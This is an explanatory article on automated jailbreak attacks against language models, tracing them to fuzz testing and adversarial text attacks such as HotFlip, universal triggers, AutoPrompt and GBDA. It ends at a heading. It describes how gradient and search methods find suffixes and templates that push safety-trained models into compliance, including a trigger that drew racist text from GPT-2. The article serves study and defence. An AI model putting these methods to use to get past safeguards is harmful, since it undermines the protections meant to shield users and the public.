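# Automated jailbreak attacks on language models and their origins in fuzz testing and earlier text attacks

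## Background on jailbreaks and fuzz testing

Automated jailbreak attacks are programs that search for inputs to make a safety-trained language model comply with requests it should refuse. Users of chat models wrote the first such inputs by hand and shared them online. Writing them takes skill and time, and developers keep changing their models, so in 2023 several research groups automated the search. Their methods build on two older bodies of work. One is the study of small, deliberate changes to a text that cause a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) to make mistakes. The other is fuzz testing, or fuzzing, in which a tester runs a program on many automatically generated inputs and watches for failures.

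### How a language model comes to refuse

A large language model is a neural network that continues text: a long chain of simple numerical operations, governed by billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It handles text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For any sequence of tokens the network computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary, and a function named softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

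P(next token is i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The software around the network picks a token, appends it and feeds the longer sequence back in, repeating this until the response is complete. It can either always pick the most probable token or draw one at random according to the probabilities, as Shen, Xiao and colleagues explain in *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (2026). With random draws, the model can refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next.

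Developers train language models in two broad stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, which does not teach it to refuse requests. In the second, developers shape its behaviour, typically with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to produce responses that the second model scores highly. For harmful requests, developers reward refusals.

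Refusal is therefore probabilistic. Training makes the opening words of a refusal very likely after certain kinds of request, and every token in the prompt has some effect on that probability. Some providers also run separate filters around a model, but the model itself has no code that checks requests against a forbidden list.

### Jailbreaks and how researchers count them

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request its safety training should make it refuse. In *GPTFUZZER*, a paper on a fuzzer for chat models, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) distinguish between the question, the jailbreak template and the complete prompt. The question is the request itself. The jailbreak template is reusable text with a slot for any question. The complete prompt, which the model receives, is the template with the question inserted.

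Suppose a model has been trained never to reveal how detective novels end. An attacker might insert the question "Who is the murderer?" into the template "A book club has sent in the following query: [QUESTION]". This template would probably fail, but one that succeeded would work for every novel, which is why much more research goes into templates than into single prompts. (These differ from chat templates, the fixed markup of role labels and delimiters that chat software wraps around every conversation before the network processes it.) Other attacks leave the question unchanged and append an adversarial suffix, a string, often resembling gibberish, that a search program has found.

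An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output. With black-box access, the attacker sees only inputs and outputs, as a customer of a commercial chat service does, and usually has a query budget, a limit on the number of calls to the model. An attacker can also optimise an attack on an open model and then try it on a closed one. An attack transfers if it succeeds on a model it was not optimised for, and it is universal if one string or template works for many different requests.

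The standard measure is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = (test requests on which the attack succeeds) / (all test requests)

An attack's success rate depends partly on how many attempts it is allowed. Suppose a researcher tries five templates on 100 questions. The best template succeeds on 60 of them, and for 85 questions at least one of the five succeeds. The top-1 success rate is then 60% and the top-5 rate 85%, with the same templates and the same model. The rate also depends on the judge, which is the rule, model or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded. A lenient judge raises every reported rate. Percentages from two papers are comparable only if the questions, the judge and the number of permitted attempts roughly match.

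### Fuzzing, from line noise to AFL

Fuzz testing dates from a stormy night in the late 1980s. Miller, Fredriksen and So recount in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1989) that one of them was working from home over a telephone line, and rain was causing stray characters to appear in his commands. He expected the noise but was surprised that it crashed basic operating system programs. According to *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability*, the project's web page at UW-Madison, Barton Miller assigned his class a systematic version of the experiment in the autumn of 1988, and the results appeared in a journal in 1990.

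Miller and colleagues used a crude set-up to test 88 utilities across seven versions of UNIX. A program named fuzz produced streams of random characters, up to 100,000 bytes long, with or without control characters. A second program imitated a terminal to feed the same random input to interactive software such as text editors. Scripts then ran one utility after another and checked for the memory dump that UNIX leaves after a crash. On each of the six versions they tested broadly, between 24% and 33% of the utilities crashed or hung, including the two most popular screen editors. IBM's version had been through commercial product testing, but its failure rate was still 24.5%. Many of the faults were elementary, such as writing past the end of an array. In one of the odder cases, a command interpreter put the user's text into an error message and passed it to a printing routine that treats percent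 signs as formatting instructions, so a few typed characters could crash the interpreter.

The experiment worked at this scale because its criterion for failure was so simple. A utility failed if it crashed or looped forever, and nobody checked whether its output was right. The criterion for deciding whether a run has failed is called an oracle, and this one required no knowledge of what any of the 88 programs was for. The same criterion let Miller's group repeat the exercise for decades. Miller, Koski and colleagues (1995), in *Fuzz Revisited*, found that the systems were noticeably more reliable than in 1990 but still had significant failure rates. Miller, Cooksey and Moore (2006), in *An Empirical Study of the Robustness of MacOS Applications Using Random Testing*, crashed only 7% of Apple's command-line utilities, but 22 of 30 graphical applications crashed or hung.

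Most programs reject purely random input within their first few instructions, so the code behind that first check never runs. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a tool by the security researcher Michal Zalewski, did the most to popularise a remedy. It measures code coverage, the record of which parts of a program a given input has caused to run, and uses it as feedback. Zalewski (2014) describes the mechanism in *implementation porn for the morbidly curious*, a post to the tool's mailing list. When AFL compiles the target program, it inserts a few instructions at every branch point and gives each point a random number. Whenever execution passes from one point to the next, those instructions combine the two numbers and increase a counter at the resulting position in a 64-kilobyte table. The table therefore records the transitions between branch points, called edges, rather than only which points were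 reached.

*Technical Details*, part of the documentation for AFL's successor AFL++, describes two further refinements. AFL uses a one-bit shift to record the step from A to B in a different position from the step from B to A. It also groups the counts into eight ranges (1, 2, 3, 4 to 7, and so on up to 128 or more), so it treats code that runs twice instead of once as new behaviour but ignores a loop that runs 48 times instead of 47.

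With that feedback, the loop in AFL++'s *The afl-fuzz approach* comes down to a few steps:

1. Load some existing inputs, the seeds, into a queue.
2. Choose a seed and trim it to the shortest form that leaves the program's behaviour unchanged.
3. Apply mutation operators, rules that turn one or two seeds into a new input. AFL's operators flip bits, add small numbers, delete or duplicate blocks, and splice two files together.
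4. Run the program on the result.
5. If the run produced a new transition, add the input to the queue as a further seed. If the program crashed or hung, save the input as a finding. Otherwise throw it away.
6. Return to step 2.

A hypothetical program shows why the method depends on step 5. The program reads a date such as 03/07/2021 and prints the day of the week. It also accepts hyphens in place of slashes, and a hyphenated date may give the month as a name. The program has a bug. When it can't find a month name in its list, it uses the empty result anyway and crashes. The fuzzer starts with one seed, 03/07/2021, and one mutation operator, which replaces a randomly chosen character of the seed's ten with one of the 95 printable characters.

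Most mutants reach no new code, so the fuzzer discards them. For example, 04/07/2021 takes the same branches as the seed. The input 03/97/2021 triggers a new message, "no such month", so the fuzzer adds it to the queue. Later, the fuzzer produces 03-07/2021. The program enters its hyphen branch, finds a slash and prints an error about mixed separators. The string isn't a valid date and doesn't expose a fault, but the fuzzer keeps it because it reaches new code. One more replacement gives 03-07-2021, which reaches the code for hyphenated dates. Another gives 03-k7-2021, which makes the lookup fail and crashes the program.

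Each attempt has a 2 in 950 chance of turning one of the slashes into a hyphen. After that succeeds, each attempt has a 1 in 950 chance of turning the other slash into a hyphen, and then a 52 in 950 chance of putting a letter at the start of the month. A fuzzer that always worked from the right seed would need about 1,450 attempts on average. A real fuzzer divides its attempts among several seeds, so it would need a few times as many. A fuzzer without feedback that made three random replacements to the original date each time would produce the combination about once in 2.7 million attempts.

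The AFL documentation compares blind and guided fuzzing runs on GNU patch, a program that applies lists of changes to files. All runs started from a dummy text file, and the long blind run used roughly as many execution cycles as the guided runs.

| Guidance | Code blocks reached | Edges reached | Most advanced input found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting file only) | 156 | 163 | none |
| Blind mutation, long run | 228 | 265 | first 4 bytes of a change list |
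| Feedback on blocks | 855 | 1,130 | almost valid change list |
| Feedback on edges | 1,452 | 2,070 | valid list, one change |
| Edges and hit counts (AFL) | 1,765 | 2,597 | valid list, four changes |

These are the developer's own figures for one program, but the gap is hard to dismiss because the guided fuzzer assembled a valid file format that nobody had described to it. However, the figures measure coverage, which is only a means to finding bugs. In a companion experiment that started from a valid file and used only simple, sequential mutations, full AFL found one crash and the other strategies found none, which is too few crashes to conclude much.

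AFL's oracle is as simple as Miller's. A crash means that the operating system has sent the program a fatal signal, for instance because it tried to access memory it isn't allowed to use, and a hang means that the program has exceeded a time limit. Neither requires interpretation. Runs are also very fast. A sample status screen in the AFL++ documentation shows 27.4 million executions in eight and a half hours, which produced 2,095 queued inputs, 19 distinct hangs and no crashes. A method can rely on mutations that almost always fail if each attempt takes about a millisecond and success is unmistakable.

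### Neural networks and the meaning of coverage

Code coverage tells a tester almost nothing about a neural network. The network is mostly a fixed series of matrix multiplications, and the same lines of code run whatever the input. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that for most of the networks they tested a single random input executed 100% of the code. The same input activated fewer than 10% of the neurons, the small units that each compute one number from the outputs of earlier units. They proposed to count neurons instead. For a set of test inputs T, a set of neurons N and a threshold t,

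neuron coverage = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

where out(n, x) is the output of neuron n on input x.

They also needed an oracle, since a misclassified image crashes nothing. Their answer was to take several networks with the same job and look for inputs on which they disagree. Starting from an image that all the networks assign to class c, DeepXplore picks one network j and adjusts the image so as to increase

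Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ f_n(x)

Here F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c, and f_n(x) is the output of a neuron n that no test has yet activated. The first term keeps the other networks at their original answer, the second pushes network j away from it, and the third raises coverage. All three terms are differentiable, so DeepXplore can use gradient ascent instead of mutating the image at random. It constrains the changes to keep the image realistic, for example by only brightening or darkening it.

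Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks for five datasets and found thousands of disagreements, on average one per second on a laptop. In their best-known example, a self-driving network steers left when shown a photograph of a road, but steers right, into the guardrail, when shown a slightly darker copy. Retraining on the generated inputs improved accuracy by up to 3%. The oracle misses any mistake that all the networks share, because such a mistake produces no disagreement.

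DeepXplore needed gradients and several models, whereas *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) stayed closer to AFL. It takes an input from a pool, mutates it at random, runs the network on it and keeps the mutant if it produces new coverage. Odena and Goodfellow rejected neuron coverage as too easy to satisfy, citing other researchers' finding that 25 random images of handwritten digits bring it close to 100% on a digit classifier. TensorFuzz instead records a vector of activations for each input, often from only the last layer or the one before it. An input produces new coverage if its vector is farther than a set distance L from the nearest recorded vector. The fuzzer favours recent additions when choosing what to mutate next. At time t, it picks an input added at time t_k with probability proportional to exp(t_k − t).

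Odena and Goodfellow tested this on three problems, comparing it with random search each time. In the first, they looked for inputs that made a digit classifier with a deliberately unsafe numerical formula produce "not a number", the value a computer returns when a calculation has no defined result. The fuzzer found such an input in all ten of its runs, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each. In the second, they compared a network with a copy that stores its numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. The two agreed on all 10,000 standard test images, but the fuzzer found nearby inputs on which they disagreed for about 70% of its starting images.

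The third problem is the closest to jailbreaking. Odena and Goodfellow trained a small model to predict text character by character on a sample of Shakespeare, and listed ten words that it should not output. The fuzzer varied the opening text by deleting, inserting or substituting single characters. In 24 hours it got the model to produce six of the ten words, while random search produced one. Each method was run only once, on one tiny model, so the result is suggestive at best. Still, the experiment has nearly all the parts of a later jailbreak fuzzer: a seed text, mutation operators, a language model as the target, and a rule for recognising forbidden output.

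Researchers soon disagreed about whether coverage in a neural network is related to faults. In ordinary code, inputs that run the same branch tend to pass or fail together, so reaching a new branch gives a real chance of finding a new bug. Nobody had shown that neurons behave this way. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, a short 2019 paper, argued that the faults credited to high coverage came from the adversarial search that accompanied it. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, from the same year, reported the finding stated in its title.

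Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran the most direct experiment in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They took two standard algorithms that alter images to fool a classifier, added a term that rewards activating more neurons, and generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks with the reward at various strengths. The correlation between coverage and errors exposed was strong and positive in only 2 of 64 comparisons, and it was negative in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. Their data support their warning against making coverage the goal of test generation well, though they did not conclude that the measure is useless.

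Their inputs were all artificial. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) studied the same question with natural images in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*. They grouped similar misclassifications, so that repeated versions of the same mistake counted as one fault, and then tested which properties of a random test set go with finding more faults. Across four networks and three image datasets, the correlation between neuron coverage and faults ranges from −0.22 to 0.29, and only 2 of 20 values are statistically significant. A measure of how varied the images are, which can be computed without running the network under test, is a better guide, though not a strong one. Its correlation with faults is positive in every case, ranging from 0.25 to 0.39.

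The case against coverage-driven testing is incomplete. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reported that retraining a network with gradient-based attacks does not repair the defects that coverage-driven tests find, so the two kinds of search seem to reach different faults. The studies of 2020 and 2021 also did not test TensorFuzz's measure of distance between activations. Attempts to design a better criterion have had problems too. Neural Coverage, a leading candidate from 2023, is based on how widely activations spread. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) show that its score can fall when a tester adds tests. For example, two inputs that give a neuron the values 10 and −10 have a variance of 100, but adding two more that give 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5. The designers of Neural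 Coverage ignore any test that lowers the score, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests, by up to 10.42% in the experiments of Kim and colleagues.

Coverage may also help detect jailbreaks of language models. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) recorded the internal activations of Llama-2-7b-chat, an open chat model from Meta, on ordinary questions, harmful questions that the model refuses, and harmful questions with an adversarial suffix. Activations for the two kinds of harmful question clustered together in an early layer but had separated by the final layer. A detector built on such activations distinguished normal queries from jailbreaks with an average accuracy of 93.61%. Activations therefore do distinguish kinds of behaviour, even if a higher count of active neurons does not predict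 more faults. However, reading them requires white-box access, and the hidden states for 8,000 queries took up 5.2 terabytes of storage.

### Two difficulties with language models

When a chat model answers a question it should have refused, it produces fluent text, as it does when it works properly. It doesn't crash, and only the meaning of the text makes the response a failure. DeepXplore's method of comparing several models helps little, because two chat models will word even the same refusal differently. TensorFuzz's list of forbidden words also helps little, because a refusal may well repeat the words of the request. A fuzzer for chat models therefore needs a judge to decide whether a response complies with the request, and the judge will sometimes be wrong.

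The judge's errors do more damage inside a fuzzing loop than in a one-off test. If the judge mistakes a rambling non-answer for a success, the fuzzer saves the template that produced it as a seed and generates variants of it, so the search drifts towards templates that the judge scores wrongly. Random sampling causes a further problem, because a chat model that samples its tokens can respond differently to the same prompt. AFL++ measures this kind of inconsistency with a "stability" score, which is 100% when a program always behaves the same way on the same input. According to its documentation, the fuzzer can't distinguish the effect of a mutation from chance when the score is low.

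The other difficulty lies in the mutations. Flipping bits suits a file format because many formats are tolerant, and because a broken field can itself lead into unusual code. Prose responds differently. Change one letter in the book-club template and the model will most likely treat it as a typing error and refuse as before. Change thirty and the scenario that the template describes is gone. Perplexity puts a number on the damage. For a text of n tokens it is

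perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ_i log P(token i | the tokens before it))

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1 in 20, the text's perplexity is 20. Ordinary writing has low perplexity, and random-looking strings have very high perplexity. Odena and Goodfellow could use random characters because their starting text did not have to mean anything. A jailbreak template usually works through its meaning, and random edits destroy meaning much faster than they create it. Yu and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite the seeds. The gradient-based attacks allow the text to be gibberish and calculate which tokens to use.

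## Attacks on text classifiers and early text generators, 2017 to 2022

Researchers could fool image classifiers several years before they had comparable methods for text. An image attack starts from the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient of the loss shows whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would raise the loss. The attacker shifts all the pixels by a tiny amount in the direction that raises it. Together, these thousands of shifts make the classifier choose a wrong label, while the picture looks the same to a person.

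This doesn't carry over to text. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) explain in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* that a reader can see any change to a sentence, and that words are discrete, so there is nothing one per cent of the way from "slow" to "fast". A network converts each token into an embedding, a list of typically a few hundred numbers. An attacker could change those numbers slightly, but the new list would almost never match a real token, so nobody could type it. Small edits can also change what a text means, in which case a different answer isn't a mistake. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, give the example of inserting "not", which can reverse a sentence's meaning.

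An attack on text therefore has to swap, insert or delete whole tokens or characters. Trying every swap is slow because a 20-token sentence and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allow about 600,000 single-token swaps, and testing each one requires a separate run of the model.

### HotFlip's estimate of a swap

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) showed how to estimate the effect of all those swaps at once. The method uses the fact that a network receives each token as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the entry for that token and a 0 for every other item in the vocabulary. The whole input is x, the loss with label y is J(x, y), and the entry for token a at position i is x_i^(a).

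Swapping a for b at position i changes exactly two entries. The entry for a goes from 1 to 0, and the entry for b goes from 0 to 1. The change is therefore a vector v with −1 in one place, +1 in another and zeros everywhere else. For a small change v, calculus gives the first-order approximation

J(x + v, y) ≈ J(x, y) + ∇J(x, y) · v

and since v has only two non-zero entries, the last term reduces to a subtraction:

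change in loss ≈ ∂J/∂x_i^(b) − ∂J/∂x_i^(a)

One forward pass through the network computes the loss, and one backward pass computes these derivatives for every position and every item in the vocabulary. These two passes and some subtractions replace the 600,000 runs. Later papers usually write the same estimate in terms of embeddings. The network's first layer looks up the embedding e_b of token b, so the estimate equals (e_b − e_a) · g, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position i.

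Ebrahimi and colleagues look for the swap that most raises the loss for the correct label. An attacker who wants a particular label looks instead for the swap that most lowers that label's loss. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives "The film is slow" a 0.10 probability of being "positive", and the attacker wants that label. The loss for "positive" is −log 0.10, or 2.30. The derivative for "slow" is 0.5, and the attacker considers three replacements.

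| Replacement | Derivative | Predicted change in loss | Predicted loss | Actual loss | Actual P(positive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unhurried | −0.4 | −0.9 | 1.40 | 1.90 | 0.15 |
| leisurely | −0.2 | −0.7 | 1.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| sluggish | 0.3 | −0.2 | 2.10 | 2.35 | 0.10 |

The estimate ranks "unhurried" first, but only "leisurely" changes the label. The estimate is a linear approximation around the original text, so it is accurate for small changes but can be wrong when a whole word is replaced. An attacker can still find "leisurely" by running the classifier on the estimate's top two candidates instead of relying on the ranking alone.

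Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, built this check into a variant called HotFlip+. It needed an average of 3.2 character swaps to change a toxicity classifier's label, compared with 4.5 for the ordinary method, but each attack took nearly three times as long.

When one swap isn't enough, HotFlip uses beam search. It keeps a fixed number of the most promising edited texts, computes new derivatives for each, adds another swap to each and again keeps the best. In their survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) point out that such step-by-step searches can miss changes that work only in combination, such as the two halves of a double negative.

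Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a classifier that reads news stories character by character and sorts them into four topics. Using a beam size of 10 and changing at most 10% of the characters, they fooled it on more than 90% of the stories, even when they counted only errors in which the classifier gave the wrong topic a probability of at least 0.9. With that threshold lowered to 0.5, they changed an average of 4.18% of the characters. In one case, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P switched the classifier's label for a story about Soweto from World to Science and Technology. Human readers' median accuracy fell only from 87.49% to 85.71% on the altered stories. Training the classifier on altered stories was a weak defence, reducing the attack's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32%.

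Replacing whole words was much harder than misspelling them. A misspelt word usually stays readable, but replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review changes the correct label. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed a swap only if the two words had similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and they did not replace very common words. Under these rules, they could fool the classifier with one or two swaps on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had labelled correctly.

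HotFlip needs white-box access, but its results can transfer. Gil and colleagues ran it on their own toxicity classifier, trained a second network to imitate HotFlip's choices, and sent comments altered by that network to Perspective, a Google service whose model they couldn't inspect. Of 136 toxic comments, 42% lost their "toxic" label. In a separate check, people marked 87.6% of altered toxic comments as toxic, compared with 89.8% of unaltered ones.

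### Breeding synonyms

Alzantot and colleagues did not use gradients and focused on preserving meaning. They assumed black-box access to a classifier that reports its probabilities. They searched with a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by selection, recombination and mutation.

The mutation operator is a routine named Perturb. It picks a word at random, favouring words with many synonyms and skipping articles and prepositions. It looks up the eight nearest words in a table of embeddings that puts synonyms close together, and drops any that are too far away. A language model ranks the rest by how well they fit the surrounding text, and Perturb keeps the best four. It then queries the classifier with each of the four and inserts the word that gives the target label the highest probability. The full algorithm runs as follows:

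1. Apply Perturb to the original text 60 times, to make a population of 60 variants.
2. Query the classifier with each variant. A variant's fitness is the probability of the target label.
3. If the fittest variant receives the target label, stop.
4. Otherwise keep the fittest variant and replace the other 59 with children. Draw two parents for each child with probability proportional to fitness, and take each of the child's words at random from one parent or the other.
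5. Apply Perturb to every child and return to step 2, for at most 20 generations.

The loop resembles AFL's, but its feedback measures progress towards the goal instead of new code reached. The evolutionary jailbreak attacks of late 2023 use the same kind of loop.

On 1,000 film reviews, the algorithm succeeded 97% of the time and replaced 14.7% of the words on average. Applying Perturb greedily to a single text succeeded only 52% of the time and replaced 19% of the words, so using a population improved the attack. Alzantot and colleagues also attacked a model for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. That attack succeeded 70% of the time. They could alter only the second sentences, which averaged nine words and so had few words to replace with synonyms.

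Twenty volunteers labeled altered reviews with their original sentiment 92.3% of the time, which is good evidence that the classifier's new answers were mistakes. The evidence that the changes were hard to notice is weaker. The volunteers rated the difference between altered reviews and the originals at 2.23 on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). That is near the middle of the scale, though Alzantot and colleagues call the difference small. Retraining the classifier on 1,000 altered reviews left it just as vulnerable to new ones, even though it learned the training examples almost perfectly.

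*TextAttack* (2020) is a software library that reimplements many such attacks. It breaks each one into a search method, a transformation that proposes changes, constraints on those changes, and a goal. Alzantot's attack uses a genetic algorithm as its search method, synonym swaps as its transformation, several similarity limits as its constraints, and a wrong label as its goal. The next important attack changed the constraints and then the goal.

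### One string for every input

HotFlip and the genetic algorithm start afresh for each text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a single short string, a trigger, that would produce a chosen prediction in front of any input. If t is an input from a dataset T, t_adv the trigger, ỹ the label the attacker wants, f the model and L the loss, they sought

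argmin over t_adv of E_{t∼T} [ L(ỹ, f(t_adv; t)) ]

The program searches for the trigger with the lowest average loss across the dataset. It starts by putting a placeholder such as "the the the" in front of each example in a batch. It averages the gradient over the batch and uses HotFlip's estimate to shortlist replacements for each position in the trigger. Working from left to right, it runs the model with the shortlisted tokens and keeps the few triggers with the lowest actual loss. It repeats this with further batches until the trigger stops changing. Averaging the gradient makes the trigger universal, because a token that helps with only one review has little effect on the average.

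The trigger is added in front of a review and leaves the review's own text unchanged. For sentiment, Wallace and colleagues banned words that express an opinion, since putting "awful" in front of a positive review would hardly count as fooling the classifier. The search returned strings of unrelated words. A three-word trigger reduced the classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and another reduced it on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. A single word reduced accuracy on positive reviews to 46%, and ten words reduced it to 13%.

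The ban on opinion words matters a great deal. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on the same reviews with opinion words allowed, and accuracy on positive reviews fell from 91% to 9%. But randomly sampling candidate triggers lowered it to 11%, and writing "bad" three times lowered it to 38%. Their best triggers are openly scornful phrases. A person who saw one at the start of a review might well call the whole text negative too, so these figures exaggerate the classifier's weakness.

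The most extreme results came from natural language inference. Wallace and colleagues took pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first and put the word "nobody" in front of the second sentence. One model then labelled 99.43% of these pairs as contradictions. The word also worked on a model that had not been used in the search, lowering its accuracy on these pairs from 90.88% to 0.50%. It worked because "nobody" is the word most strongly associated with contradictions in the training data, and all three models had learned to rely on that association. Triggers against pairs that do contradict each other were much weaker, lowering accuracy by only 8 to 19 percentage points on average.

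### From changing a label to choosing the output

An attack on a classifier has to change the model's prediction without changing the correct label. Madsen and colleagues define an adversarial example this way, and they call the result a counterfactual if the edit changes the correct label too. Much of the effort in HotFlip's word-level version and in the genetic algorithm goes into keeping the correct label the same.

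An attack on a text generator succeeds if the generator writes what the attacker wants. There is no correct label to preserve, so the added string can be nonsense, which removes most of the constraints on the search. But the attacker now has to specify the desired text in a form that a loss function can use, and needs a way to judge the output.

Wallace and colleagues moved towards this goal with question-answering models, which copy their answer from a paragraph. They picked an answer, such as "january 2014", and searched for words to place around it, then put the resulting text, called a trigger, at the start of every paragraph. One model gave exactly that answer to 44.0% of 713 "when" questions. The rate was 45.3% when they changed only the date, to "april 2015", so most of the effect came from the surrounding words. When they shortened every question to the word "when", the trigger worked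 every time. The model was largely selecting date-like text in a familiar context. On three other models, the original trigger succeeded 18% to 31% of the time.

Their other target was GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2019. A competent generator continues whatever the user has written, so no trigger could force the same sentence after every input. They aimed for a type of content instead and chose racist text, as a harmful case. They wrote 30 example statements of about ten words each and searched for the trigger that minimised the average over those examples of

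Σ_i log(1 − p(y_i | t_adv, y_1, …, y_{i−1}))

where y_i is the i-th token of an example. Each term falls as the model gives the next token a higher probability, so the search finds a string after which such statements become likely continuations. They had first included sample user inputs in the average as well, but leaving them out gave similar results.

The resulting trigger was six tokens of near-gibberish. Wallace and colleagues read 100 of GPT-2's continuations and found explicit racism in 63. One telling word from the trigger, used alone, produced explicit racism in only 2 of 100. The full trigger also worked 58% of the time on a version of GPT-2 about three times the size, although the search had used only the smaller model.

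The trigger attack on GPT-2 had the main parts of the 2023 suffix attacks: a meaningless string, a gradient-based search, a target text that the search makes more likely, and transfer to another model. It wasn't yet a jailbreak, because GPT-2 hadn't been trained to refuse requests. GCG, the best known of the suffix attacks, used the same parts against models that do refuse.

### AutoPrompt: the same search without an attack

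A year later, *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020), which Wallace co-wrote, used the trigger search to test what models had learned. The paper studied BERT and RoBERTa, which learn by filling in blanks in text. Researchers had tested such models with handwritten prompts, such as a film review followed by "this movie was" and a blank. A poor score could mean that the model lacked the knowledge, or only that the prompt was badly worded.

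AutoPrompt keeps the input and the blank and searches for the words in between. It treats certain words in the blank as votes for each label and adds up their probabilities. At every step it takes one position in the prompt and scores each token w in the vocabulary by

e_w · ∇ log p(y | prompt)

where e_w is the token's embedding, y is the correct label, and the gradient is taken with respect to the embedding now at that position. This is HotFlip's estimate without the term for the current token, which is the same for all candidates and so can't affect their order. The program then runs the model with each of the top 10 to 100 candidates on a separate batch of data and keeps the best. The gradient makes the shortlist and the model's actual output decides, as in the example of the slow film.

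On film reviews, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 85.2% with a handwritten prompt to 91.4% with one found by search, and BERT's rose from 63.2% to 82.3%. On a test of factual knowledge, BERT ranked the right word first 43.3% of the time, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier single prompt. Shin and colleagues barred proper nouns and the training answers from these prompts, so the search couldn't simply insert common answers. The selected prompts are mostly ungrammatical, and their purpose is often impossible to guess.

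AutoPrompt weakens the view that triggers only exploit bad data. It shows that strings that mean nothing to a reader can steer a model towards correct answers as well as wrong ones, using the same search with a different quantity to optimise. *PromptAttack* (2022) reversed the goal again and selected prompt tokens that make a model's predictions worse. Shin and colleagues describe AutoPrompt's greedy search as sometimes brittle, and its search for film-review prompts took two days on eight graphics processors.

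### GBDA: searching over probabilities

Every method so far moves from one complete string to another. Guo and colleagues made the search continuous. Their attack, Gradient-based Distributional Attack or GBDA, gives each position in the text a row of adjustable scores Θ_i, with one score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the row into probabilities π_i, and the model receives a weighted average of embeddings:

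e(π_i) = Σ_j (π_i)_j e(j)

If a position is 70% "film" and 30% "movie", the model receives 0.7 times one embedding plus 0.3 times the other. The blend varies smoothly with the scores, so the search can use ordinary gradient descent. However, it may settle on a blend that fools the model when no actual word does.

Guo and colleagues reduce that risk with a device called the Gumbel-softmax. It adds a random number g_ij to each score and divides by a temperature T before applying softmax:

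(π̃_i)_j = exp((Θ_ij + g_ij)/T) / Σ_v exp((Θ_iv + g_iv)/T)

At low temperatures almost all the weight falls on a single token, and each token comes out on top about as often as its probability π_i requires. The model therefore sees inputs that are close to real text, while the formula remains differentiable. The quantity that GBDA minimises has three parts:

margin loss + λ_lm × improbability of the text + λ_sim × (1 − similarity to the original)

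The first part, the margin loss, is zero once a wrong label's score exceeds the correct label's by a set amount. The second is the text's negative log-probability under a language model, from which perplexity is calculated. The third compares the contextual embeddings of the original and altered texts. At each position, the original token starts with a score of 12 or 15 and all others with 0. With BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, this gives the original token a probability of about 84% or 99%. After 100 steps, the attacker samples texts from the final probabilities until one fools the classifier.

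On news stories, GBDA cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5%, while an earlier black-box attack left it at 10.6%. An attacker can also sample any number of texts from the final probabilities and try them on other models. Guo and colleagues optimised on GPT-2 and then attacked BERT, using only the labels BERT returned. On restaurant and shop reviews, they reduced its accuracy from 97.3% to 2.6% with an average of 43 queries per text. The earlier attack reduced it to 5.1% with an average of 273 queries. This comparison slightly favours GBDA because its query count excludes the computation on GPT-2.

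It is less certain that the altered texts keep their meaning. Guo and colleagues measured similarity with a sentence encoder, which is itself a neural network. Some of their examples look doubtful. In one, "no assigned value" becomes "varying assigned value", which may well change the correct answer. Without the penalty on improbable text, the results are full of nonsense.

GBDA can replace tokens but can't insert or delete them, and it adjusts about three million numbers to attack a 100-token text. The tokens it chooses may also change when someone types the resulting text. For example, the search may choose "jui" followed by "cy", but the software may split the typed word "juicy" into "juic" and "y". In Guo's experiments, about 2% of tokens changed this way, with little effect on the results.

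The method did poorly against chat models in 2023, but researchers still use it elsewhere. *SPARTA* (2025) includes it as a white-box baseline in tests of a system that combines text and images. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses the method's blended embeddings to calculate how sensitive models are to changes in text.

### One language model tests another

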